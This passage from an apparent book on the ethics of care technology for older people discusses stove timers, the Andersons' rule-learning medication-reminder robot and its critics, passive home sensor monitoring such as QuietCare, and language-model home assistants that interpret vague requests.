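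The heating limit and the stove timer both cut off heat after a fixed time, but the stove is harder for the person to restart. When the thermostat's extra heat runs out, she turns the dial as she always has. When the stove goes off, the cook has to recognise that a device did it and remember an unfamiliar procedure for switching it back on. Some home-care professionals thought it "almost impossible" for their clients to learn this. A timer like that may stay in the kitchen as a safety device long after the person has stopped cooking, and it would be counted as a success if it were judged only by the absence of fires.

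The people involved may not all want the person to keep cooking. Nygård (2009) found that professionals who provided stove timers agreed that the purpose was safety, but disagreed about who was responsible for the timer and who its user was. James and Clark report that some professionals called the device a "life saver" that let people go on cooking and stay at home longer. Most of those in the same study saw it as a precaution for people who should no longer be using the stove at all. A timer meant to help someone keep cooking has to be easy to restart and allow enough time for the meals they actually make, whereas one meant for someone who should no longer cook only has to cut the power, and somebody else has to take responsibility for that person's meals.

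Even a stove guard can go wrong. For *It is very convenient when it works*, Svärdh, Lorenzini and colleagues (2025) interviewed Swedish home-care workers. One was cooking on all four burners in a client's kitchen when the stove guard activated. She took out its battery but still could not get the burner to start, so the client got microwaved brown beans without the pork meant to go with them.

Better instructions would help. *New horizons in cooking and mealtime interventions for mild cognitive impairment*, a 2026 review, covers a stove-timer programme for 788 people with diagnosed or suspected dementia. They received too little guidance on using and adapting the timers, and 87% relied on professional help. A timer could also warn the cook before cutting the power, and cut it only if nobody responded by turning the ordinary knob. The warning would have to be easy to understand, since some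 people found the beeping of existing devices annoying and others may no longer know what an alarm means.

These repairs help little if the device arrives too late. Professionals told researchers that people can feel insulted when someone questions their ability to use a stove they still manage well, so families and services tend to wait. By the time they get the device, the person may be unable to learn to use it or to say whether they want it. One relative said that the technology seemed very nice but that the dementia had "progressed too far". An earlier conversation could have covered safety and also which meals the person most wanted to keep cooking and how long those meals take.

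## A medication reminder that must decide when to call someone

A medication reminder cannot make anyone swallow a tablet, unlike a stove guard, which can cut the power without the cook's agreement. When a person refuses, the reminder can leave them alone, remind them again later, warn them that it will report the refusal, or report it. COACH's reward values penalized calling a caregiver so heavily that the program would never do it. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, built a reminder centered on deciding when to call.

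### What the overseer enters

The Andersons first applied their method to cases where health workers' patients refuse treatment, then to a medication reminder program, and later to Nao, a small humanoid robot. In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, they describe how Nao walks to the patient, brings the medicine, talks with the patient and, when necessary, e-mails an overseer, typically a doctor.

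The overseer enters the time of the dose, the most harm that missing it could do, and how many hours that harm would take to develop. The overseer also enters the most good the medicine could do and how long that benefit would take to disappear. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a version in which the choices for harm include "none", "some" and "considerable". The robot uses these entries to calculate how the case for acting grows over time. If a missed dose could do considerable harm within four hours, and the harm grew evenly, the robot would count half of it after two hours.

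The robot follows a rule that the Andersons derived from sample cases. It should challenge a refusal whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely neglect the patient's welfare. Their earlier rule for health workers, which they explain in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), was a form of soft paternalism, because the worker should challenge the patient only if the decision was also not fully autonomous, for instance because the patient had misunderstood something. The reminder's rule lacks this condition, and the Andersons assume that the patient is a competent adult, so the robot may press someone who understands what they are refusing. This is closer to hard paternalism, though a mild form, since the patient can still say no.

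### From judgments to a rule

The Andersons work with *prima facie* duties, which bind unless a stronger duty overrides them in a given case. The reminder's three duties are to prevent harm, do good and respect autonomy. Each possible action gets a score for each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction. Ethicists then judge which of two actions is better in particular cases, and a learning program looks for a rule that agrees with all their judgments.

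One of their cases concerns a medicine that would only make the patient more comfortable. The patient doesn't want it at the prescribed time, and the Andersons hold that the system should not notify anyone. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, illustrate the case with these scores:

| Action | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | 0 | +1 | −2 |
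| Don't notify | 0 | −1 | +2 |

The learning program uses only the differences. The rule must accept the better action minus the worse one, (0, −2, +4), and reject the reverse, (0, +2, −4).

*GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) describes a program that learns such rules in conversation with an ethicist. The program starts with the loosest possible rule, under which every action is preferable to every other, and raises the minimum difference required for each duty until the rule rejects everything it should. In the comfort case, it is enough to reject any action that scores four points worse than the alternative on autonomy.

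Suppose the ethicist adds a case where missing a dose is dangerous and notifying is right. Notifying scores +1 on preventing harm, staying silent scores −1, and the other scores are the same as before. The difference is now (+2, +2, −4), and the rule wrongly rejects notifying because it scores four points worse on autonomy. The program therefore adds a second clause that accepts any action scoring at least one point better on preventing harm. It also limits the first clause, which no longer accepts staying silent when that scores two points worse on preventing harm. After two judgments, the rule ranks preventing harm above autonomy, and autonomy above comfort.

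GenEth can also detect when its list of duties is too short. If two cases have identical scores but the ethicist judges them differently, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicist must then change a judgment, use a finer scale or name a feature that distinguishes the cases.

The machine could instead compare each new refusal directly with stored cases, without using a rule, as some other machine ethics researchers have done. This suits the view that no general principle captures every situation. The Andersons prefer a rule because people can inspect it and trace each clause to the cases behind it. Their learning method also works with few examples, which matters because ethicists agree on few cases. Being able to inspect the rule is an advantage in a device that may report someone to a doctor. But the rule shows only how the scores led to the action. Telling the patient that the robot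 called because harm outranked autonomy would not explain why missing this tablet counted as harm.

### A painkiller and a dangerous omission

A later version of the robot has six actions, seven duties and ten facts that it checks, such as whether its battery is low and whether the patient has refused medicine. A decision tree, built from examples that the project's ethicist supplied, turns these facts into scores. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, publish the scores for a patient who has refused after a reminder. This is part of their table:

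| Action | Staying ready for work | Preventing harm | Doing good | Respecting autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| Return to waiting | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Remind again | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Returning to waiting is the closest the robot comes to accepting the refusal. It scores +1 for doing good, presumably because a waiting robot is free to help with something else.

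The published scores suit a drug that is dangerous to miss. Warning is two points better than waiting on preventing harm, two worse on doing good and one worse on autonomy. One of the rule's ten clauses accepts any action that is at least one point better on preventing harm and no more than two points worse on doing good, so warning beats waiting. The clause also limits two other duties, but they make no difference here. Warning beats notifying because they differ only on autonomy, where warning scores −1 and notifying −2. The robot therefore warns the patient, and notifies the overseer only if the patient doesn't respond positively. Reminding again ranks last of the six actions, although the earlier Nao program could repeat a reminder.

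If the medicine is a painkiller and skipping it only makes the patient less comfortable, every score for preventing harm becomes 0 and the others stay the same. The clause that favoured warning therefore no longer applies. Waiting scores two points better on doing good and one better on autonomy, which satisfies a different clause, so the robot leaves the patient alone.

If warning scored just one point better than waiting on preventing harm, the robot would warn. The robot's choice can therefore depend on whether the overseer sees pain as a harm or merely a lack of comfort. Anderson and Anderson imagine such a change in a care home. A resident who is busy talking puts off a medicine meant to make him more comfortable, and the robot accepts this. Later, when a doctor has indicated that the resident will soon be in much pain without it, the robot reminds him, explains the problem and, when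 he doesn't agree to take it, tells a nurse.

The clause about harm sets no effective limit on violations of autonomy, so one point of harm outweighs any violation the scale can express. The patient's chance to respond before the robot calls the overseer also depends on a one-point difference in scoring. If the ethicist had scored notifying the overseer at −1, the rule would have treated it as equal to warning the patient, and the robot could have reported the refusal immediately.

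### Five ethicists and a demonstration

Anderson and Anderson tested their rules with what they call an Ethical Turing Test. It had 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, patients who refuse treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Five ethicists answered them, and Anderson and Anderson report that 123 of the 140 answers, or 88%, matched the system's. On every question, most of the ethicists agreed with the system.

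The result is less impressive than it looks. About 60% of the questions came from the cases used to train the rules, so the system could hardly get those wrong by its makers' standards. One of the five ethicists worked on the project and agreed with the system every time. The other four agreed with it 95 times out of 112, or 85%. The ethicists disagreed with the system most about refused treatment, the area closest to a refused tablet, but agreed with it much more about medication reminders.

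The Andersons called the Nao version of the robot a "first demonstration" in Scientific American, and later described it as working at a prototype level. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) presents the later version in a simulated robot and a real one. The care-home scenes are imaginary. None of this was a trial with patients, so it provides no evidence about whether people who refused a tablet found the warnings fair or took their medicine more often.

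### Whose judgment the rule inherits

The rule can be no better than the judgments it was trained on. Hooker and Kim object that moral intuitions are inconsistent and affected by irrelevant details, and that professional ethicists do little better than other people. They acknowledge that their evidence on the last point is indirect, because it concerns whether ethicists act on their own moral beliefs.

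The Andersons reply that ethics is a field of expertise, and that people who have long thought about it are more impartial and consistent. They also argue that a machine should not decide alone where ethicists disagree. Hooker and Kim answer that doing nothing is also a choice. When someone refuses a tablet, the robot beside them will either tell somebody or not, whether or not the experts agree. Notifying a person gives the decision back to a human, but the patient can then no longer keep the refusal private.

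Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, argues that the people to ask are those who receive care, their relatives and their carers. She also thinks three duties are too few because they leave out dignity and privacy and do not separate physical health from mental well-being. Her proposed system would show each user sample conflicts, build a profile of how that person ranks such values, and keep adjusting the profile as the user judges the system's decisions. It would intervene less often for someone who values independence highly than for someone who worries about their health.

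Misselhorn's idea of a profile for each user would address the main weakness of a rule that treats everyone alike, although nobody had built such a system when she proposed it. She also recognizes that asking people is not always enough, because some older people have come to believe they don't deserve treatment. She suggests talking this through in interviews or discussion groups. Without those conversations, a profile could record such a person's despair as a strong preference for being left alone.

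In the 2021 interview, Susan Anderson accepts a role for the public in setting rules for driverless cars, but still wants applied ethicists to lead in general. These positions are fairly easy to combine for a medication reminder, because experts and patients know different things. A pharmacist knows which drugs are dangerous to miss, and an ethicist may spot an inconsistent rule, but neither knows whether a particular woman would mind her son hearing that she had skipped a tablet.

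### Consent instead of a score

Hooker and Kim's second criticism, in their paper for the 2018 AI, Ethics and Society conference (AIES), is that the Andersons turn autonomy into one number among several. The score needed to protect someone's autonomy then depends on how many people profit from violating it, and it should not. Hooker and Kim imagine a company that has an innocent manager jailed to please its shareholders. If 10,000 shareholders each gained a point, the violation of her autonomy would need a score of −10,001 to prevent the jailing, but with only one shareholder, about −2 would be enough.

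This example applies to a system that adds up its scores, and the Andersons' system doesn't add them. The Andersons rejected simple weights because weights cannot capture how duties interact, and the minimum differences in their clauses are meant to capture this better. Hooker and Kim also accept that the scores work when a single patient is the only one to benefit. But the underlying worry applies to the published rule in another form, because a single point of harm is enough to override autonomy altogether.

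Their alternative starts from the idea that people act for reasons, so every action has the form "if these conditions hold, do this", which they call an action plan. A machine violates someone's autonomy when it interferes with that person's reasonable plans without their informed consent. Suppose someone plans to cross a road when no cars are coming. Pulling them back from an empty road violates their autonomy, but pulling them out of the path of a car they haven't noticed does not, because they never planned to cross in front of one.

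By this standard, notifying an overseer is not in itself a violation, even if the patient would prefer that nobody knew, because that preference is not a plan. It becomes a violation if the report leads to the loss of privileges the patient meant to use, unless the patient agreed to this beforehand. Hooker and Kim's rule for the machine is to notify the supervisor if the patient has given informed consent to notification and does not take the medicine on time. They add that staff should discuss the consent instead of handing over a pile of forms, and that patients need a realistic alternative to agreeing.

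The rule has a clear advantage over the scores, because patients can know in advance what will happen if they refuse. But it treats all drugs alike, so it would report a skipped comfort tablet as readily as a missed heart drug. Its account of autonomy also seems too narrow. A man who keeps a refusal from his daughter may be trying to avoid a quarrel, and calling her would defeat that purpose even if he lost no privileges. Consent given on admission can also go out of date, as the consent of Xcel's customers did. A better agreement would specify which drugs warrant a call, how long to wait before calling and whom to call, and it would let the patient change these terms later.

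### First ask why

The robot records only whether someone refused a tablet. They may refuse because it makes them sick, because they can't swallow it, because they have already taken it, or because they think someone is poisoning them. These reasons call for very different responses. If they have already taken it, repeated reminders could lead them to take a second dose, which might be more dangerous than missing one.

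The Andersons' first program came closer to dealing with this, because its training cases included patients' reasons for rejecting treatment, which affected whether the decision counted as autonomous. Their method, GenEth, could bring reasons back, since it prompts for a new feature when the existing scores cannot explain a difference in judgment. The robot would still need a way to find out the patient's reason.

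For care ethics, that is the main fault in the design. A good carer would first ask why the patient refused, as both Noddings's receptive attention and Tronto's responsiveness require. The robot instead works out how much pressure to apply. None of its six actions is to ask for the reason, including "engage", which is for patients who have not moved for some time.

Adding the question would not require a new rule. If asking why had the same scores as warning, except for a 0 on autonomy, it would rank first for the dangerous drug. But for the painkiller, waiting would still rank first, and the robot would leave without learning that the tablets made the patient sick and that a different painkiller might help. To make the robot stay and ask, the ethicist would have to give the question +2 for doing good.

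The patient's answer can also change what the robot should report. A nurse can act on "She says it makes her dizzy," while a report of "refused" mostly leads to another attempt to persuade her. The patient should be able to decline to answer, and when a missed dose is dangerous within minutes, the robot may have to call someone before asking.

Human carers don't always ask either. *Challenges and Strategies of Informal Caregivers in Medication Management for Older Adults*, a review, cites a study in which 59% of carers checked directly that the person had swallowed their medicine, 31% inspected the containers, and only 7% asked. The study covered monitoring, not refusals, but a robot trained to copy ordinary practice might learn to inspect people more than talk to them.

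### Dispensers in real homes

Most devices now in homes are simpler than the Andersons' robot. Medherent, made for people with serious mental illness, is a locked dispenser on the wall that a pharmacy loads with up to 30 days of medicine in packets. According to *Medication Dispensing Patterns Among Individuals With Serious Mental Illness*, it alerts the person when a dose is due and produces missed-dose alerts to help coordinate care. A dispenser like this can record whether a packet came out, but a packet left inside is weaker evidence than a refusal, since the person may be asleep, in hospital or taking tablets from an old box.

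Ghanem, Baby and colleagues (2025), in *Compassion Fatigue, Satisfaction and Automated Medication Dispenser*, put automated dispensers in the homes of seven older people whose relatives helped with their medicine. The relatives rated the hassle of managing the medicine at the start, after two weeks and after three months, and their scores did not change significantly. With seven pairs, the study could have missed a small or moderate effect, but its results do not support the common promise that a dispenser will relieve families of this work.

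A 2025 review, *Systematic Review of Effects of Medication Dispenser Use by Home-Dwelling Older Adults*, is somewhat more encouraging. Five of eight studies found significant results for blood pressure, cholesterol or long-term blood sugar. Three looked at the burden on carers. Dispensers did not seem to increase it, and they reduced the overload on people caring for someone with dementia. However, one study found that carers had more tasks. The review found no studies of how dispensers affect care professionals.

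That gap matters because a person has to answer the alerts. Suppose a nurse looks after 100 people who take medicine twice a day and miss one dose in 20. A device that reported every missed dose would send her ten alerts a day. If two of those doses were dangerous to miss, a rule like the Andersons' would send her at most two, and she could call both people. She would not hear about the other eight, including anyone who had stopped taking a painkiller because it made them sick.

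## Home sensors that report on an older person

Home sensors can report on an older person's whole day, including when she got up, how often she went to the refrigerator and how long she spent in the bathroom. Engineers call this *passive monitoring* because she doesn't have to do anything. A pendant alarm brings help only if its wearer presses the button, which someone who has fainted cannot do. Sensors avoid that problem, but they also monitor her on days when nothing is wrong.

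### From movement to an alert

QuietCare, a system sold in the United States, used five sensors in each apartment. *Sensor-Based Passive Remote Monitoring and Discordant Values* (Berridge, Chan and Choi, 2019) describes a temperature sensor and one sensor each at the refrigerator, bathroom door, bedroom door and front door. The software compared new readings with the resident's usual pattern of movement. It raised an alert if nobody came through the bedroom door in the morning, if someone did not leave the bathroom within a given time, or if nothing moved in the home for a while. Mozer's house announced a long stay in the bathroom to everyone within earshot, whereas QuietCare sent the alert to a call centre. Relatives and social workers could also look up slower changes in the pattern.

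The Dutch city of Breda paid for a similar system for older people living alone. According to *A Multiple Stakeholder Perspective on the Drivers and Barriers for the Implementation of Lifestyle Monitoring*, its software took two weeks to learn a person's routine, and relatives then followed her activity on a phone or tablet. If she had flu or a grandson staying with her during those two weeks, the software's baseline would have reflected an unusual routine. In *Human-Centered Ambient and Wearable Sensing for Automated Monitoring in Dementia Care*, a review of 48 studies, Kadem, Masri and colleagues (2025) say that a reliable baseline takes years of data.

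Some systems also have pressure sensors in the bed that register when someone gets in or out. None of these sensors detects an emergency directly, so the readings can be the same for hours whether a woman has collapsed in bed or is sleeping late.

### Fifteen false alarms for one fall

Suppose a woman who lives alone has a fall she can't get up from once every two years. The system raises an alert on 95% of days when she has such a fall and on 2% of other days. Over 730 days, it raises an average of 0.95 real alerts and 0.02 × 729, or about 14.6, false ones. Only 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 14.6), or about 6%, of its alerts are therefore real.

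Even a 2% error rate produces mostly false alarms, because there are 729 ordinary days on which the system can make that error and only one day with a fall. Halving the rate would still leave nearly eight false alarms for each real one. At 2%, staff in a building with 100 such residents would get about two false alarms a day and one real alert a week.

A designer can reduce false alarms by making the system wait longer. If the woman takes a 50-minute bath every Sunday, a 45-minute limit on the bathroom produces 52 needless alerts a year. A 75-minute limit produces none, but after a fall she would lie on the floor for an extra half-hour. Which limit is better depends on how bad each outcome is, and more data about her baths would not settle that.

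If *p* is the chance that something is wrong, an alert is worth sending when:

p × harm of a missed emergency > (1 − p) × harm of a needless alert

Someone who thinks a missed fall is 50 times as bad as a needless call should want an alert whenever the chance of a real fall is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. If they think it is only 10 times as bad, the threshold rises to 1 in 11, or about 9%. The alerts in the example, which have a 6% chance of being real, are worth sending under the lower threshold but not the higher one. A company will probably lean towards the lower threshold, since a missed fall could ruin its reputation and a needless call does it very little harm. Both kinds of error affect the resident, but she may never learn that anyone chose a threshold.

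### QuietCare in six apartment buildings

Clara Berridge, who studies ageing and technology, examined how older people responded to QuietCare in six subsidised apartment buildings in an American city. A not-for-profit organisation had offered it there for six years at $5 to $15 a month. Her 2019 paper with colleagues draws on interviews with 20 residents, 11 emergency contacts (nearly all relatives) and 10 staff.

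Only 23 residents were using the system at the time, and eight others had given it up in the previous year. The social workers said that residents born in the United States usually accepted it because they had fallen before and hoped it would help. Chinese and Korean residents expected less from it. They tended to accept it if they had little contact with their families or did not want to make things difficult for the social worker who recommended it.

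None of the more than 200 residents born in Russia accepted the sensors. Most already had a pendant alarm through Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, and they wanted help from a person. "Why should I depend on a piece of plastic for my life?" they would ask. One was angry that a neighbour who needed a home aide was offered only the sensors. The neighbour did not qualify for Medicaid and could not afford an aide.

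Chinese and Korean residents withdrew at the highest rate, and false alerts were a major reason. An alert could interrupt a son at work or send a daughter on a long drive to check. The social workers said that the complaints came from the mothers rather than their children, and that some mothers begged to have the system removed. It was making them feel like a burden, although they had accepted it partly to avoid being one.

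A false alarm can do more harm than a needless phone call. One Korean-speaking woman was out when a false alert brought the emergency services, who broke down her door. The building superintendent told her to pay for the damage, and she didn't speak enough English to argue. She was still upset two years later.

The call centre tried to reach the resident before anyone else, but its operators began in English and brought in an interpreter only after someone answered, apparently to save time and money. One social worker taught residents to shout "Chinese, Chinese, Chinese!" if the phone rang in an emergency. A resident said that under stress "you forget everything so you speak Chinese."

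*Active subjects of passive monitoring* (Berridge, 2015) reports that residents variously adopted the system, refused it, withdrew from it or creatively "misused" it. The system's built-in assumptions about how older people live caused many users unwanted disruptions and threatened their freedom to behave as they liked at home. The woman with the Sunday bath, for example, could avoid a phone call by getting out after 40 minutes. *Medicaid Becomes the First Third-Party Payer to Cover Passive Remote Monitoring* cites a warning that monitored people may "normalize" their behaviour in this way. If she cut her bath short, the system would appear to have become more accurate, a problem that Mozer's heating shared.

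These were small studies of one system. The account of cultural differences comes more from social workers than from residents, and Berridge and colleagues caution against applying it to whole groups.

### What the staff and the owners gained

Berridge found that staff and relatives mainly wanted safety and efficiency, while residents also cared about privacy, control and contact with other people. The sensors let staff notice changes without knocking on doors, but social workers also took on the job of promoting the product to residents, most of whom didn't want it. *Decision Making and Use of Remote Monitoring Technology in Low-Income Independent Living*, Berridge's doctoral dissertation on the same buildings, describes how supervisors pressured social workers, who then pressured residents.

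The social workers avoided the words "monitor", "image" and "watching", and eventually compared the sensors to those that open the building's automatic doors. The comparison was fair in one respect, since many residents feared a hidden camera and there was none. But unlike the door sensors, the home sensors kept a record of a resident's movements and could lead to a phone call to her son.

Monitoring that a resident freely chooses is not paternalistic. But in these buildings, the person recommending the sensors was also the person residents relied on for public services, and one of the few who spoke their language. Some residents said yes to preserve that relationship, so their answer is poor evidence that they freely chose to have their movements recorded.

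The owner of a building may benefit more clearly. Patel and Gunnarsson (2012), in *A Passive Monitoring System in Assisted Living Facilities*, compared two similar facilities for a year, one of which used QuietCare. That facility had significantly fewer falls per week and kept more of its residents. But with only one facility in each group, any other difference between them could explain the result, and Patel worked for GE Healthcare, the company behind QuietCare. Still, assisted living has staff nearby who can act on an alert within minutes, whereas the same sensors in Berridge's independent-living buildings sent alerts to a call centre.

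### Assumptions about age

Cristina Voinea, Tenzin Wangmo and Constantin Vică argue in *Paternalistic AI* (2024) that AI for aged care can be paternalistic because it builds in assumptions about age. With home sensors, these assumptions could affect the choice of alert threshold. A designer who assumes that older people are frail and value safety above everything else will set a low threshold. The system then acts on those assumptions in a woman's home, though nobody asked her whether they fit her. If she stays in bed until noon, someone telephones, whereas people would assume her 45-year-old son was tired if he did the same.

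*Smart homes, private homes?* (Birchley, Huxtable and colleagues, 2017), an interview study of 20 researchers on a large British smart-home project, gives evidence that designers do build in such judgments. The researchers often proposed user choice as the answer to ethical problems, but ethical views that restricted choice were usually taken for granted and built into the design. They also treated privacy mainly as a matter of who gets the data, and thought less about what it is like to be watched at home. One, a video specialist, was happy to have footage of herself hopping shown at a conference but did not want people to know where she was at each time of day, which is roughly the information a home sensor system gives a relative.

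A fall is more likely to be serious at 85 than at 45, so a system that ignored age would be worse at its job. That justifies paying more attention to older people's falls, but it does not show what any particular person wants done about them. Some of the Chinese and Korean residents in Berridge's study questioned whether they wanted early rescue from a severe illness at all, saying, "When the time comes, I am ready." A threshold based on average risk cannot account for such preferences, so someone has to ask each person, and ask again later in case they first answered on a bad day.

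### Staying at home, and a relative's worry

The usual case for monitoring is that it lets people stay in their own homes. A few door sensors may be a small intrusion for someone who would otherwise have to move into a care home, where she would be observed far more. Refusing to monitor someone can also be neglect, particularly if she lives alone and nobody visits.

Sensors can pick up changes that people miss. Kadem and colleagues describe a system that followed a 90-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease for 490 days. Its data mostly agreed with a nurse's regular interviews, but also revealed some changes the nurse had not yet identified. Kadem and colleagues also cite a report that sensors in nursing homes reduced falls by 71%.

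The evidence that sensors keep people at home is weaker. Kadem and colleagues cite some studies in which monitoring seemed to help people live independently for longer. They also cite a study by Gathercole and colleagues, in which people given assistive technology did not live independently for longer than people given a basic pendant alarm. Most of the studies in the review were small and lasted weeks or months, which is too short to show whether someone avoided a care home. Families therefore have reason to be wary of anyone who presents sensors as the only alternative to moving.

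A second argument is that relatives have needs too. If a daughter lies awake wondering whether her father has fallen, care ethics gives no reason to disregard her need just because she is the carer. Constant worry can also leave her too exhausted to help him. In a study of 14 family members that Kadem and colleagues cite, monitoring allowed families to share care among more people. The relatives thought this outweighed the loss of privacy, though the privacy lost was mainly the older person's.

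A daughter's worry about her father doesn't justify collecting everything the sensors can record. If she needs to know that he is up, one message by ten o'clock is enough. A log of his trips to the toilet may only give her more to worry about, and so could alerts with 15 false alarms for each real one.

### Whom the system works for

Suppose the sensors show that a woman has started going to the bathroom five times a night. A system working for her might tell her about the change and suggest mentioning it to her doctor. If it worked for her son, it would tell him, and he might start talking about care homes. Her doctor would want to know because the cause could be an infection or a new drug. She may be willing to share the same readings with her doctor but not with her son.

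Fetterolf (2025) points out that worried families, understaffed care homes and companies seeking profit all have reasons to want such technology. An older person therefore has good grounds to ask who wants it installed.

*Dynamic Agent Affiliation* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used storyboards to ask healthy older people and people in cognitive decline about an AI agent that might have to report someone's decline. Participants liked the idea, especially because the agent could reduce the burden on their families. They expected it to work for the older person at first and gradually shift to working for the caregivers as the decline progressed, eventually making decisions more as the caregivers would.

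This answer is sensible, but it doesn't settle who decides when the shift should happen. If the agent judges that the person has declined and then starts taking instructions from her son, she could lose control of it because of its own assessment, which she may be unable to dispute. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, found that older adults saw the agent as a companion and did not expect its role to change, while caregivers saw it becoming an adviser to the adult children. They leave open how one agent could both advise the caregiver and advocate for the older adult.

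*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 45 people with cognitive impairment who used conversational AI for health and companionship, through interviews with 31 of them and with caregivers of the other 14. Protective features helped people with severe impairment but could restrict those with mild impairment, so an early shift toward protection can do harm. As impairment progressed, conflicts between safety and autonomy became less visible because people were less able to notice or resist the restrictions. The study didn't look at home sensors, but the same could easily happen with monitoring, and a family might think a mother has accepted it because she has stopped complaining.

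It would be safer for the woman to decide early on who may receive which information, and what would have to happen before that changed. Someone other than the son could confirm that it had happened. She should also be told when the agent begins to answer to him, even if she might forget.

### What the son does not know

Many older people already control what their families know about them. For *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Lee, Deshields and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten older people on low incomes, each with a friend or relative who helped them, three times over about three weeks. The older people were aged 64 to 86, and all reported cognitive decline beyond normal ageing, though none had a dementia diagnosis.

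The older people divided their requests among many helpers and told each one only what that person needed to know. A neighbour driving someone to an appointment would learn the time and place but not the reason. Many hid needs from their children that they discussed openly with friends. An 86-year-old woman who used a power wheelchair and had a catheter left her front door unlocked so that a neighbour could come in each morning and help her put on her trousers. She worked hard to keep this from her son, who had a full-time job and three children. "I try not to call him any more than I have to," she said.

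If someone visits an older woman every morning to help her dress, a sensor on her front door would record each visit. Sending that record to her son's phone would expose the arrangement, even though the system was meant to keep her safe.

But secrecy also had drawbacks. Her unlocked door was itself a risk. Other participants skipped meals, put off bathing for fear of falling, cancelled medical appointments and lived among piles of belongings that left only narrow paths through their rooms. They wanted to avoid burdening anyone and to stay in their homes, but Lee and colleagues think these compromises made them more likely to have to leave. The helpers did not comment on any of this, perhaps out of tact.

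Lee and colleagues suggest that an AI could act as an "early noticer". At first it might send a nearby friend one small task, without explaining the older person's condition, and only later give distant family a brief summary. It could also look for errands that overlap. If a neighbour is already going to the pharmacy, the AI could ask her to pick up the older person's prescription, which meets the need without telling the family anything.

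The study did not ask participants what they thought of such an agent, so it can't show that they would accept one. To notice piles of clutter, the agent might need a camera, which many of them would presumably hate. The gradual approach to disclosure is more promising than the sensing. If the agent notices that someone has missed an appointment, it should first ask her about it, then offer help from someone she has chosen. Following soft paternalism, it should contact her son without her agreement only if she is in serious danger and doesn't understand the danger, so embarrassment about a catheter would not justify contacting him.

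### Someone else's workplace

The sensors would also monitor the neighbour at the front door and a paid carer. For *We Are the Dirty Hands* (2026), Green, Ruth and colleagues held workshops with 18 personal health aides, who work in people's homes, and six certified nursing assistants, who work in care facilities. The participants discussed an imagined system of sensors, a voice assistant and an app for caregivers.

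The aides expected the system to give them more work, since they would have to learn how it worked and help their clients use it. They also feared that it would reduce their hours or threaten their jobs. The nursing assistants worried less about being replaced and more about how the system would fit with their institutions' rules. Green and colleagues found that care workers could end up responsible for problems with the system that they had neither the support nor the authority to fix.

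Participants disagreed more about how being visible would affect them than about whether they would be visible. Sensors could document difficult working conditions, which would help people who work alone and may face harassment. But the same data could make a good worker look idle. If an aide sits still for 40 minutes holding a frightened client's hand, a motion sensor records no activity. Green and colleagues recommend giving care workers control over how others interpret information about their work. Here, the aide could add a note before her employer saw the record.

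The workshops explored fears about a hypothetical system, so they cannot show how common such problems would be. But Kadem and colleagues report that staff in care settings have raised similar concerns about surveillance, and note that surveillance could affect morale and make it harder to recruit and keep workers. A client also loses out if her aide no longer feels able to sit with her.

### Asking the resident first

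Kadem and colleagues say that consent from people with cognitive impairment should be an ongoing process. This is especially important for sensors in the walls, because someone who changes her mind about a wristband can take it off, but she may not remember the sensor above the bathroom door. Every few months, the family or a care worker could go through the arrangement with her, show her what the system has recorded and who has seen it, and watch how she reacts. A switch that pauses the sensors for an evening would let her withdraw consent without explaining herself.

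The review also describes alternatives to alerting a caregiver. Some systems give subtle feedback in the home, and many older adults like receiving information about their own health and routines. One design combines sensors with a digital notebook that shows the person which tasks she has finished and reminds her of the others. The review does not compare these approaches directly with ordinary alerts, so it is uncertain how well they would work in an emergency.

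A simple version for emergencies would play a tone and give the resident ten minutes to press a button before it contacted anyone else. In the earlier example, if she answered nine out of ten false alarms, her family would get about 1.5 needless alerts in two years instead of 14.6. If she could never answer after a real fall, the chance that an alert reaching them was real would rise from 6% to about 39%. However, the system would also wait ten minutes before alerting them to a real fall.

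This would not suit everyone. A person with dementia might not know what the tone meant, or might press the button out of habit while lying injured. Others would tire of proving they were all right. A resident who can use it could also choose who gets the alert if she doesn't respond. The woman with the catheter might choose the neighbour who already comes in every morning, and not her son.

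## Home assistants that interpret vague requests with language models

People can tell a home assistant why they are spending a long time in the bathroom or why they want more heat, which a motion sensor or a dial can't detect. The patient in the January house could say, "I have a fever, so keep my room warmer tonight." An assistant built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language, could raise the temperature until morning without needing a prewritten rule about fevers or recording the change as a lasting preference.

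Most requests are vague. "Make the bedroom comfortable" doesn't specify the temperature, the brightness, the noise level or how much the person is willing to spend. Older voice assistants matched requests against fixed templates and often failed on requests like this. A language model can turn the request into a plan using the state of the devices and a record of the person's earlier choices. Without a record, the model relies on what its training text suggests people usually want.

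### From "ready for sleep" to a list of commands

*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes IoTGPT, an experimental assistant that controls devices through Samsung's SmartThings platform. The paper's running example is the request "make the bedroom ready for sleep", which IoTGPT handles in three stages.

*Decompose* splits the request into tasks. The software gives the language model a list of the home's devices so that it doesn't propose closing blinds the home doesn't have. The model might suggest adjusting the air conditioner, setting the humidifier and dimming the sleep light.

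*Derive* turns each task into commands that the devices accept, but leaves any unstated values blank. The air conditioner's commands would be to switch on, set the mode to [blank] and set the temperature to [blank].

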